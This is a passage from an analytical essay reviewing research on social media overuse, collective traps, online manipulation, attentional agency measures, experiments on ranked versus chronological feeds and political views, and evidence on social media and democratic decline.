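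Sceptics add that each new medium provokes the same alarm. That is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence, including the alarm in much popular writing on phones. It is a weaker objection to an experiment in which adults were willing to give up money to be locked out of their own apps. In the 2020 survey, social media and smartphones were among the five activities people most often felt they did too much or too little, along with exercise, saving and diet. Television ranked lower.

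### Staying because everyone else stays

A user with perfect self-control might still wish that a product didn't exist. If all her friends arrange their evenings on Instagram, leaving means missing those evenings. Her decision to stay shows that she prefers using it to being the only one without it, but she could also prefer that nobody had it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked about deactivating the other students' accounts along with hers. The choices had real stakes because the researchers could carry them out.

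To leave alone, the average user wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. To have everyone leave, herself included, she would have paid $28 and $10. Taking a world without the app as zero, these averages imply the following values for a user over four weeks:

| | Nobody uses it | Everyone uses it, including her | Everyone uses it except her |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $0 | −$28 | −$87 |
| Instagram | $0 | −$10 | −$57 |

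If a TikTok user's position is counted as zero when nobody uses the app, it is −$28 when she and everyone else use it, and −$87 when she alone leaves. She therefore asks for $59 to leave by herself, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, herself included. These answers are consistent, and neither involves weakness of will. The app has made life without it worse for anyone who leaves alone, and users spend time on it to avoid that.

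Students without accounts felt the same pressure, and would have paid $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. Among active users, 64% on TikTok and 48% on Instagram were worse off because the product existed. The published version (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) has the same main conclusion, that welfare is positive by the standard measure but negative when it includes the effects on non-users.

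These results call for some caution because college students have unusually dense social networks, and four weeks is a short time to replace an app with other ways of keeping in touch. Some students may also have used the question about everyone to express disapproval of social media. That would inflate the $28, though it is harder to see why it would raise the $59.

This affects the large estimates of consumer surplus at the start of the section. They usually measure how much a person would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. By that method, TikTok is worth $59 to a student, but part of that is the value of avoiding a harm that TikTok's popularity creates. Inferring that people benefit from a product because they use it therefore requires assuming that their choices in the moment match the ones they would make in advance, and that the product hasn't made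 the alternative worse. The experiment on limits casts doubt on the first assumption for many users, and the study of students casts doubt on the second.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues note that if one person's overuse makes the app livelier and life off it lonelier, her friends will use it more too, and then form habits of their own. Their 31% estimate does not include this effect.

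Agreements can help people out of a collective trap, but time limits can't. "Wait Until 8th" is a pledge by American parents not to give their children a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. It takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined. School phone restrictions work in a similar way, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that they can improve pupils' wellbeing, results or both. Those studies mostly compare schools or periods with different rules, without assigning the rules at random. The gains could also come from fewer distractions in class rather than from escaping a collective trap.

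### Which preference counts?

Setting a time limit is behaviour, so the economists' objection to surveys doesn't apply to it. A woman who caps Instagram at 30 minutes on Sunday and overrides the cap on Monday night reveals two conflicting preferences, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which one a product should serve.

Allcott and colleagues' model counts the choice made in advance, on Sunday, as the true one and attributes the difference on Monday to temptation. That is often reasonable, but a user may know something by Monday that she didn't know on Sunday, for example that a friend has just had a baby and is posting pictures. A rigid limit would then keep her from pictures she has good reason to want to see. Limits that users can override after a delay are an attempt at a compromise. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait lets her decide more calmly and still go on if she wants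 to. The limits built into Apple and Google phones mostly let users override them at once.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a deeper reason for siding with the considered choice. In a 1971 essay, he observed that people have desires about their own desires. Someone may want a drug and also want not to want it. If she takes the drug, she acts on a desire she has but doesn't identify with, and Frankfurt thought she could truthfully say that a force other than her own will had moved her. He contrasted her with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is happy to have it.

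Two people may both scroll until one in the morning and leave identical records on the platform, though one likes being a person who stays up watching videos and the other wishes the pull would go away. On Frankfurt's account, only the second has a complaint about her freedom. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of disempowerment, and rules that cut everyone's use by the same amount would take away something the first person values.

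Critics ask why a desire about a desire should have more authority than an ordinary one, since outside influences can produce both. A man who reads every week that phones are ruining his brain may come to wish he used his less, though he enjoys it and it does him no harm. Reflection gives him some protection, because he can ask whether the articles are right. Teenagers are a harder case because, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. They may therefore have no considered preference for the product to satisfy or frustrate.

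### When does influence become manipulation?

Critics who call these products manipulative claim that people act against their own aims and also that someone else makes them do it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They argue that it can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

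The definition of manipulation requires the influence to be hidden. Persuasion gives a person reasons she can weigh, and coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, but in both cases she knows she is being influenced. A manipulated person doesn't know, so she can't take the influence into account. By this standard autoplay is a doubtful case, because everyone can see the next episode start. Suppose instead that a feed used a woman's past behaviour to predict that she replies when angry, and showed her more to be angry about. This fits the definition much better, because she sees the posts but not why she was shown them. The fit is still awkward if nobody at the company meant to exploit her anger and the software only predicted replies, so the definition works best where a company knows about the effect and keeps it.

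Popular writers often make the stronger claim that persuasive design takes control of people's attention and they can't stop it. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, calls this the control argument and rejects it. He argues that attention isn't always either directed by the person or seized by a stimulus, because past rewards, moods and motives also shape what people notice. He also points out that targeted advertising often fails. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or fraudulent, and in a 2009 study, 8% of users produced 85% of all clicks.

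The point about advertising is weak, because a platform can hold someone's attention for two hours without selling her anything. Even so, White's conclusion agrees with the experiment. People who cut their use by 39% when paid $2.50 an hour still had control of their attention, but they had trouble using it when nobody was paying them. Past rewards shape what a person notices, which could be one reason.

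White proposes a different harm, building on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on "value capture". People come to a platform with rich and rather vague values, such as being good company or understanding the news. The platform offers simple scores, such as likes and followers, and people begin to care about the scores instead, narrowing their attention to whatever raises their scores. If this is common, it is more troubling than lost sleep, because people whose aims have changed in this way may reflect carefully and find nothing wrong, whereas someone who stays up too late can still consult her own aims and object.

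White takes the term "automated influence" from the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar (2022), who use it for analysing people's data with AI and targeting them to shape their behaviour. They too doubt that it usually does grave wrong to individuals. They object mainly to the power it gives over groups. Suppose a campaign's messages make one voter in 200 switch sides. Hardly anyone's freedom has suffered much, but the margin between the parties has moved by a percentage point, and whoever controls the system has a power that no one voted to give them. Individual consent doesn't solve this, because each person agrees only to her own small part. Benn and Lazar therefore want political communities to decide together how to distribute this power, which makes choice a matter of collective control as well as private willpower.

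### Measuring control over attention

A regulator or researcher who wanted to act on any of this would need a measure. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, propose one for attentional agency, which they define as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Their model has a user, an "advocate" who wants to be seen, such as an advertiser or influencer, and a platform that orders the posts. Each post has a value to the user and a value to the advocate, and posts near the top count for more because people pay more attention to them. The platform picks the order that maximises

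λ × (total value to the user) + (1 − λ) × (total value to the advocate),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives the user. Two ratios describe the result:

- pull = the value the user gets ÷ the most the platform could have given her
- push = the value the advocate gets ÷ the most the platform could have given it

Suppose a screen has room for two posts, and the second gets half as much attention as the first. A friend's news is worth 10 to the user and 0 to the advertiser. A recipe is worth 6 to the user and 1 to the advertiser. A sponsored post is worth 2 to the user and 10 to the advertiser.

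| λ | First post | Second post | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friend's news | Recipe | 100% | 5% |
| 0.6 | Friend's news | Sponsored post | 85% | 48% |
| 0.5 | Sponsored post | Friend's news | 54% | 95% |
| 0 | Sponsored post | Recipe | 38% | 100% |

A small change in λ, which the user can't see, moves her from 85% to 54%. If she and the advertiser valued the same posts, both ratios could reach 100%. Platforms already estimate values like these to rank posts, so in principle they could report pull and push for different groups of users and show, for example, whether older people get less of what they want.

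The measure's weakness is that platforms infer the user's values from her behaviour. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and cite attentional addiction as a case where people attend to things that aren't good for them. The formula also can't account for the benefit of closing the app, because no post can be worth less than zero to the user. Someone who meant to be asleep by eleven could still be up at half past twelve, watching exactly the videos he finds hardest to resist, and the platform would score 100% for pull. A better version would take the values from ratings like those Milli and colleagues collected, or from the limits people set for themselves, and would allow another video to count as a loss.

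## Do ranked feeds change citizens' political views?

On Twitter in 2023, the ranked feed showed people angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological feed would have. Critics infer that such feeds also make citizens worse at forming political views and judging their officials. To test this, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds, so that any later difference between the groups' views should come from the feed or from chance.

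Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, usually on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives her own party 75 degrees and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Some experiments also measure issue polarisation, which is how far apart the two sides are on policy, or ask for opinions on particular events. One of these measures can change while the others stay the same.

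### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics work with its own researchers to run experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram. The best known, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved randomly chosen volunteers from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months.

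The volunteers' feeds changed a great deal. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, because more of the feed came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. The volunteers also spent much less time on both platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

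Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured. They found no change in turnout either.

Two related experiments had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the amount of political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. Polarisation stayed the same, and in one analysis participants knew less about the news. The other reduced content from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Neutral content mostly replaced it, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

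Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, said they didn't know why such large changes in the feed had so little effect. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggest that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people get political information from many other places. Participants' friends may also have kept their ranked feeds and passed on what they saw there.

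### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta changed the feed used as the comparison. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate the effect and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

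In the original experiment, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If a chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the experiment's ranked feed would contain about 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts, Facebook's ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 78, and the gap would be 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment. But a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden some of the changes' effect.

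The public still knows little about the changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, which describes 12 of the 63 changes. Facebook demoted posts containing phrases linked to claims of voter fraud, demoted news pages it rated as poor, and stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old. It withdrew several of these measures at the end of November or in early December, weeks before the experiment ended.

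Meta told *Science*, the journal that had published the experiment, that it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. The original authors stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that another ranking system might give different results.

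The journal's editors decided the paper needed no correction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. But they published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), to alert readers to the problem. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

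The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from false news, and has less bearing on the findings about attitudes. The experiment may have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was calmer than usual, and so missed an effect of the ordinary one. That possibility is a reason to doubt the null result, but it doesn't show that the ordinary feed changes anyone's views.

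### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiment started on a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who started on a chronological one. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 3,759 started on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. The researchers worked without X's involvement and paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks between July and September.

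This amounted to two experiments. In one, some people who began on the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed. In the other, some people who began on the ranked feed switched to the chronological feed. The rest kept the feed they started with. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
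| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off changed these opinions by a point or less, which could easily be chance.

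After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same views as people who had been using it all along (third column). This would follow if the ranked feed has most of its effect early and the effect then lasts. It could also be a coincidence, because the two groups had initially chosen different feeds and differ in other ways.

The effects are modest and imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on views of the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Answers to all the questions on policy and current events combined shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, less than what researchers usually call a small effect. Party identification and affective polarisation didn't change in either experiment. Hodler suggests in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) that opinions on current issues shift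 more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinions, though the sample is too small to be sure.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%, so even the ranked feed had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The sources of posts differed more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Seeing fewer news posts may have mattered as much as seeing more conservative ones, but the experiment changed both at once and can't separate their effects.

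### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Suppose a man turns on the ranked feed, sees several posts by a conservative activist and follows her. When he goes back to the chronological feed, he still sees her posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone he follows. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the feed he had before he turned it on.

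The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, and the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. People who switched it off didn't change the kinds of accounts they followed. If something similar happens on Facebook, Meta's volunteers would still have been following accounts recommended over the years when they moved to the chronological feed, and the experiment would have found little effect even if the algorithm had changed their views earlier.

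The researchers knew which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who had begun on the chronological feed, so the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the table amounts to about ten extra followers of conservative accounts. The shift in opinion about Zelensky was twice as large in percentage points, so new follows are probably only part of the explanation. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one than other people do, for example because they care more about control. Adjusting for age, education, race and use of X didn't remove the difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off, but the researchers had no measure of personality.

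The experiment has other limits. Participants reported their own opinions, and the evidence that they kept to their assigned feed is also mostly self-reported, with 85% saying they did so always or most of the time. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the results. The study also covers only one platform over seven weeks. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that findings from one-off experiments like this go out of date quickly because the platforms keep changing. X has since rebuilt its ranking around a different model and weights, so the 2023 results may not describe its feed today.

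### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments on chronological feeds change many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) changed only the amount of political hostility. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X and had a language model check the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Before any changes to the feed, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

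In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The extension did not change their feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added hostile posts for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and adding them raised it by 23%.

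Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). The effect was similar for both parties. It is small, about the difference between rating the other party at 30 degrees and at 32, and both intervals come close to zero. But the two treatments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

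Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation, but this doesn't mean that a week with fewer hostile posts undoes three years of growing hostility. They took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

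Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This also means that a platform could make people feel better or worse about their political opponents without most of them noticing.

Piccardi and colleagues didn't need X's permission, which matters because platforms rarely agree to take part in such research, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out. But the extension worked only in a web browser, so participants had to give up the app for ten days.

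### A six-month test on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a much larger scale. They altered the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. They tested five ways of changing a feed:

- moving up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned;
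- doing the same while also moving down insults and moral outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about each party;
- replacing political posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably find valuable;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Taken together, the changes narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. All five changes appeared to reduce polarisation, but the reduction was statistically significant only for adding news and for moving constructive posts up while moving outrage down. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Wellbeing, empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change. Knowledge of the news didn't improve, even among people whose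 feeds contained more news.

The result is close to that of Piccardi and colleagues, and Stray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side reduced polarisation by 0.96 degrees. Three experiments with different methods have found effects of one or two degrees, which is more convincing than any one result alone. Still, only three of the ten main outcomes in the six-month study changed significantly, and the final survey drew 3,739 responses. The true effect could also be larger, because the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

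Reducing polarisation didn't always reduce use. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than a minute a day, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those shown extra news or posts that contradicted stereotypes. A less pleasant feed may do people some good politically, but a company that ranked by satisfaction alone would not choose it.

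### Paying people to leave before an election

To test the effect of leaving a platform altogether, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left became less politically polarised and knew less about the news. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and reported somewhat higher wellbeing.

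The 2020 project repeated the test on a much larger scale. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay off it for the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of about five extra weeks away.

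This time the effects on affective and issue polarisation were close to zero, as were the effects on belief in the election's legitimacy and on turnout. The large sample makes these estimates precise. The turnout figures come from state voting records, so they don't depend on people's memory or honesty. People who left either platform participated less in politics, mostly because they participated less online.

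Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on knowledge overall, but further analysis suggests that people who left knew less about general news and may also have been less likely to believe false stories circulating online. On this evidence, people get both news and misinformation from Facebook, so someone who leaves it to become a better judge of politicians may also miss some of what those politicians have done.

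Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump. Gentzkow told Nieman Lab that the estimate implies a drop of about one percentage point in Trump's vote share. He said this could happen if 1% of voters switched from Trump to Biden, or if 2 to 3% of Trump's voters stayed home. The result didn't meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it is only weak evidence. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect is in the same direction as their own findings on X.

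Meta's emergency changes can't easily explain why the study found no effect on polarisation, because participants got their accounts back the day after the election and most of the changes came around then or later. The study has more serious limits. Fewer than 1 in 500 of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited ended up in the main sample, and people who will give up Facebook for $150 may not be the ones it influences most. The study was far larger than the 2018 one, but it took place during a presidential campaign that also reached people through every other medium, so five weeks without Facebook may have made less difference.

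### How null and positive results can both be right

Put side by side, the experiments look contradictory until one compares what they changed and what they measured.

| Experiment | Change | Affective polarisation | Other political results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed, three months | No significant effect | No significant effect on knowledge or other main attitudes |
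| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed on, seven weeks | No significant effect | More conservative opinions on current issues |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed off, seven weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, one week | About 2 degrees down or up | More or less anger and sadness while scrolling |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, up to six months | Down 1.5 degrees | Slightly more trust in others |
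| Allcott and colleagues (2024) | No Facebook or Instagram, five weeks | Close to zero | Less political activity online |

The only experiment that started people on a ranked feed found that their political views changed, while experiments that took a ranked feed away found little change. This is what we would expect if the feed's effects last after it is removed. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* similarly notes that the Meta results don't rule out that social media created polarisation in the past.

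Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one is also an imprecise way to reduce hostility. On Facebook, it made the feed more civil but less reliable, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Removing only hostile posts has a more predictable effect.

Measures of polarisation can miss a shift in opinion. Suppose Democrats average 30 on a scale of conservative opinion from 0 to 100, and Republicans average 70. If a feed moves everyone up by 5 points, the whole electorate has become more conservative but the gap is still 40. A uniform shift can't fully explain the results on X, where mainly one side moved. But a person can also change their views about Zelensky without changing their feelings about the Democratic Party.

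Platforms also differ in how much politics they show, and a feed with little politics has less opportunity to change anyone's political views. About half the posts in X's feeds in 2023 were political. Iyer reports that on Facebook, posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw in the months around the 2020 election. The Facebook figure leaves out political posts without a link, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to matter.

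All these experiments change the feeds of a few people and leave everyone else's alone, so they miss the effects of ranking on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking teaches people which posts will spread, and so gradually changes what there is to read. A councillor who posts about road repairs and also attacks her opponents might find that only the attacks get noticed, and so write more of them. Her followers would then see more attacks in either feed, and an experiment that compares the two feeds would find no difference, although the algorithm had made both worse. The same reasoning suggests that a better ranking could do more good across a whole platform than it does for a few thousand volunteers.

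To measure this, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities and compare them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining experiments at a relevant scale with models of how the effects arise. Until someone does that, the results above describe only how a feed affects individual readers.

### When is a changed opinion a loss of agency?

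A ranked feed can give people good or bad reasons to change their minds, and a survey that asks only about their views can't distinguish the two. Suppose a woman ranks crime higher among her concerns after seven weeks on a ranked feed. She may have read accurate reports of a rise in burglaries near her home, which would help her judge her mayor. Or she may have repeatedly seen the same three frightening videos from distant cities and concluded that her own street is dangerous.

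None of these experiments can distinguish the two women. Gauthier and colleagues' results are somewhat worrying, because X's algorithm replaced much of the news in people's feeds with posts by activists and entertainers. But their study didn't test whether participants' beliefs became less accurate or their reasoning worse. In other experiments that tested knowledge, ranked feeds did no measurable harm compared with chronological ones, and leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of the news. The evidence that feeds can change opinions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they weaken political judgement.

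Most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants didn't notice that their feeds had been altered, yet many came to feel warmer towards their political opponents. They had agreed to take part in a study, but users of a platform that did the same would not have. Anyone who objects to hidden influence should object to that, even if they like the result. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing a feed to shift people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions.

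Whether people chose the feed that influenced them also matters. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer a chronological feed and 26% a ranked one. Yet 76% of the participants in the X experiment were using the ranked feed when the experiment began. The difference is partly because the heaviest users of social media prefer ranked feeds, by 44% to 38%, and probably also because the ranked feed was the default and most people never changed it. A user who has tried both feeds and prefers the ranked one has less reason to object to it, even if it changes her opinions.

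One percentage point of the vote, the uncertain estimate for Facebook in 2020, can decide a close election, so Benn and Lazar's worry about power over whole groups applies here. Newspaper owners and broadcasters have long had this kind of power, but their audiences and rivals can see what they publish. A ranked feed is different for each user, so outsiders have trouble finding out which way it leans. Gauthier and colleagues had to recruit thousands of people and record their feeds to find this out for one platform in one summer.

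## Has social media weakened democracy as a whole?

The number of countries becoming less democratic rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Social media spread to most of the world over the same twenty years, and critics blame it for part of the decline. The experiments on feeds and on leaving Facebook can't settle whether the critics are right, because they compare people living in the same country under the same politicians.

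An experiment that compares people who quit Facebook with people who stay can miss effects that reach both groups. Suppose a party notices that its angriest politicians get the most attention online, and nominates one of them for president. People who quit Facebook still see her on television. If her campaign makes everybody feel 5 degrees colder towards the other party, that shift won't show up as a difference between the two groups. The experiment can also miss effects that spread through friends or take years to build up.

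Social media may also weaken democracy through its effect on newspapers. *The Weaponization of Information Technologies and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) points out that local news outlets have closed throughout the world as the internet has spread. When a town loses its only reporter, even residents who have never used social media know less about their mayor.

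Researchers look for such effects by comparing whole regions, age groups or countries over many years. But these groups differ in many ways besides their use of social media, which makes causes harder to identify.

### How far has democracy declined?

Nord and colleagues use data from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project in which experts rate each country's political institutions. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, free speech, the courts and the legislature's power to check the government. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of people living in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Its score for legislative limits on the president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for elections held steady.

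The size and timing of the global decline depend on how one takes the average.

| Average | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| Weighted by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

Both weighted averages began to fall before Facebook launched in 2004. The average that counts every country equally began to fall after 2012, when smartphones and social media were spreading quickly. A weighted average can fall without any country becoming less democratic, for example because China's share of the world economy grows. Political scientists still disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide or has only stopped advancing.

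### What 496 studies found

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles reporting quantitative studies, all published before mid-September 2021. It defines digital media broadly, from having internet access to using a particular platform. For the ten political outcomes that researchers had studied most, it reports 354 measured associations with digital media use, each coded by whether it was good or bad for democracy. For example, an association counted as good if heavier users took part in politics more, and as bad if they expressed more hatred.

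Most results on political participation were good for democracy. Results on political knowledge and the variety of news people see also tended to be good, though less consistently. Most results on trust in institutions, polarisation, populism, hate and exposure to misinformation were bad. Only 24 of the articles used methods that can identify causes, and their findings broadly agreed with the rest.

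The same person can contribute to both good and bad results. A man who becomes furious with the other party and joins his first protest, for example, increases both participation and polarisation.

Studies found most of the benefits in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harms in Europe and the United States. That may partly reflect where researchers have looked, since few have studied authoritarian countries. Whether a loss of trust is bad for democracy also depends on what people are losing trust in. In Malaysia, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian government, which supporters of democracy might welcome. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues therefore left the causal results from authoritarian countries open to interpretation.

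Counting results in this way doesn't measure how large the effects are, and a survey of a few hundred people counts as much as an analysis of millions. Researchers may also have left null results unpublished. For outcomes that are good for democracy, such as participation, 76% of the results that pointed either way were favourable when the researchers hadn't shared their data, but only 58% when they had, so the benefits may be somewhat overstated. The review also came too early to include the experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which mostly found no effect on political attitudes.

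### The arrival of 3G

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, have stronger evidence about cause and effect. 3G was the first mobile network that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones, and it helped social media grow quickly. Some regions got 3G years before others. The economists compared the spread of 3G with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

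Suppose confidence in the government falls from 50% to 45% in a region that gets 3G, and from 50% to 48% in another region of the same country that is still waiting for it. A recession or a national scandal could explain the 2 points that both regions lost. The other 3 points are the estimated effect of 3G. This reasoning works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the researchers ran several checks:

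- Confidence did not begin to fall before 3G arrived.
- Lightning causes power surges, which make mobile networks more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with many strikes. Lightning has no obvious connection with politics, and an analysis based on the delays it predicts confirmed the result.
- The older 2G networks, which allowed texting but very little browsing, did not reduce approval of the government.
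- Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

In the average region, 39% of the population gained access to 3G over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%.

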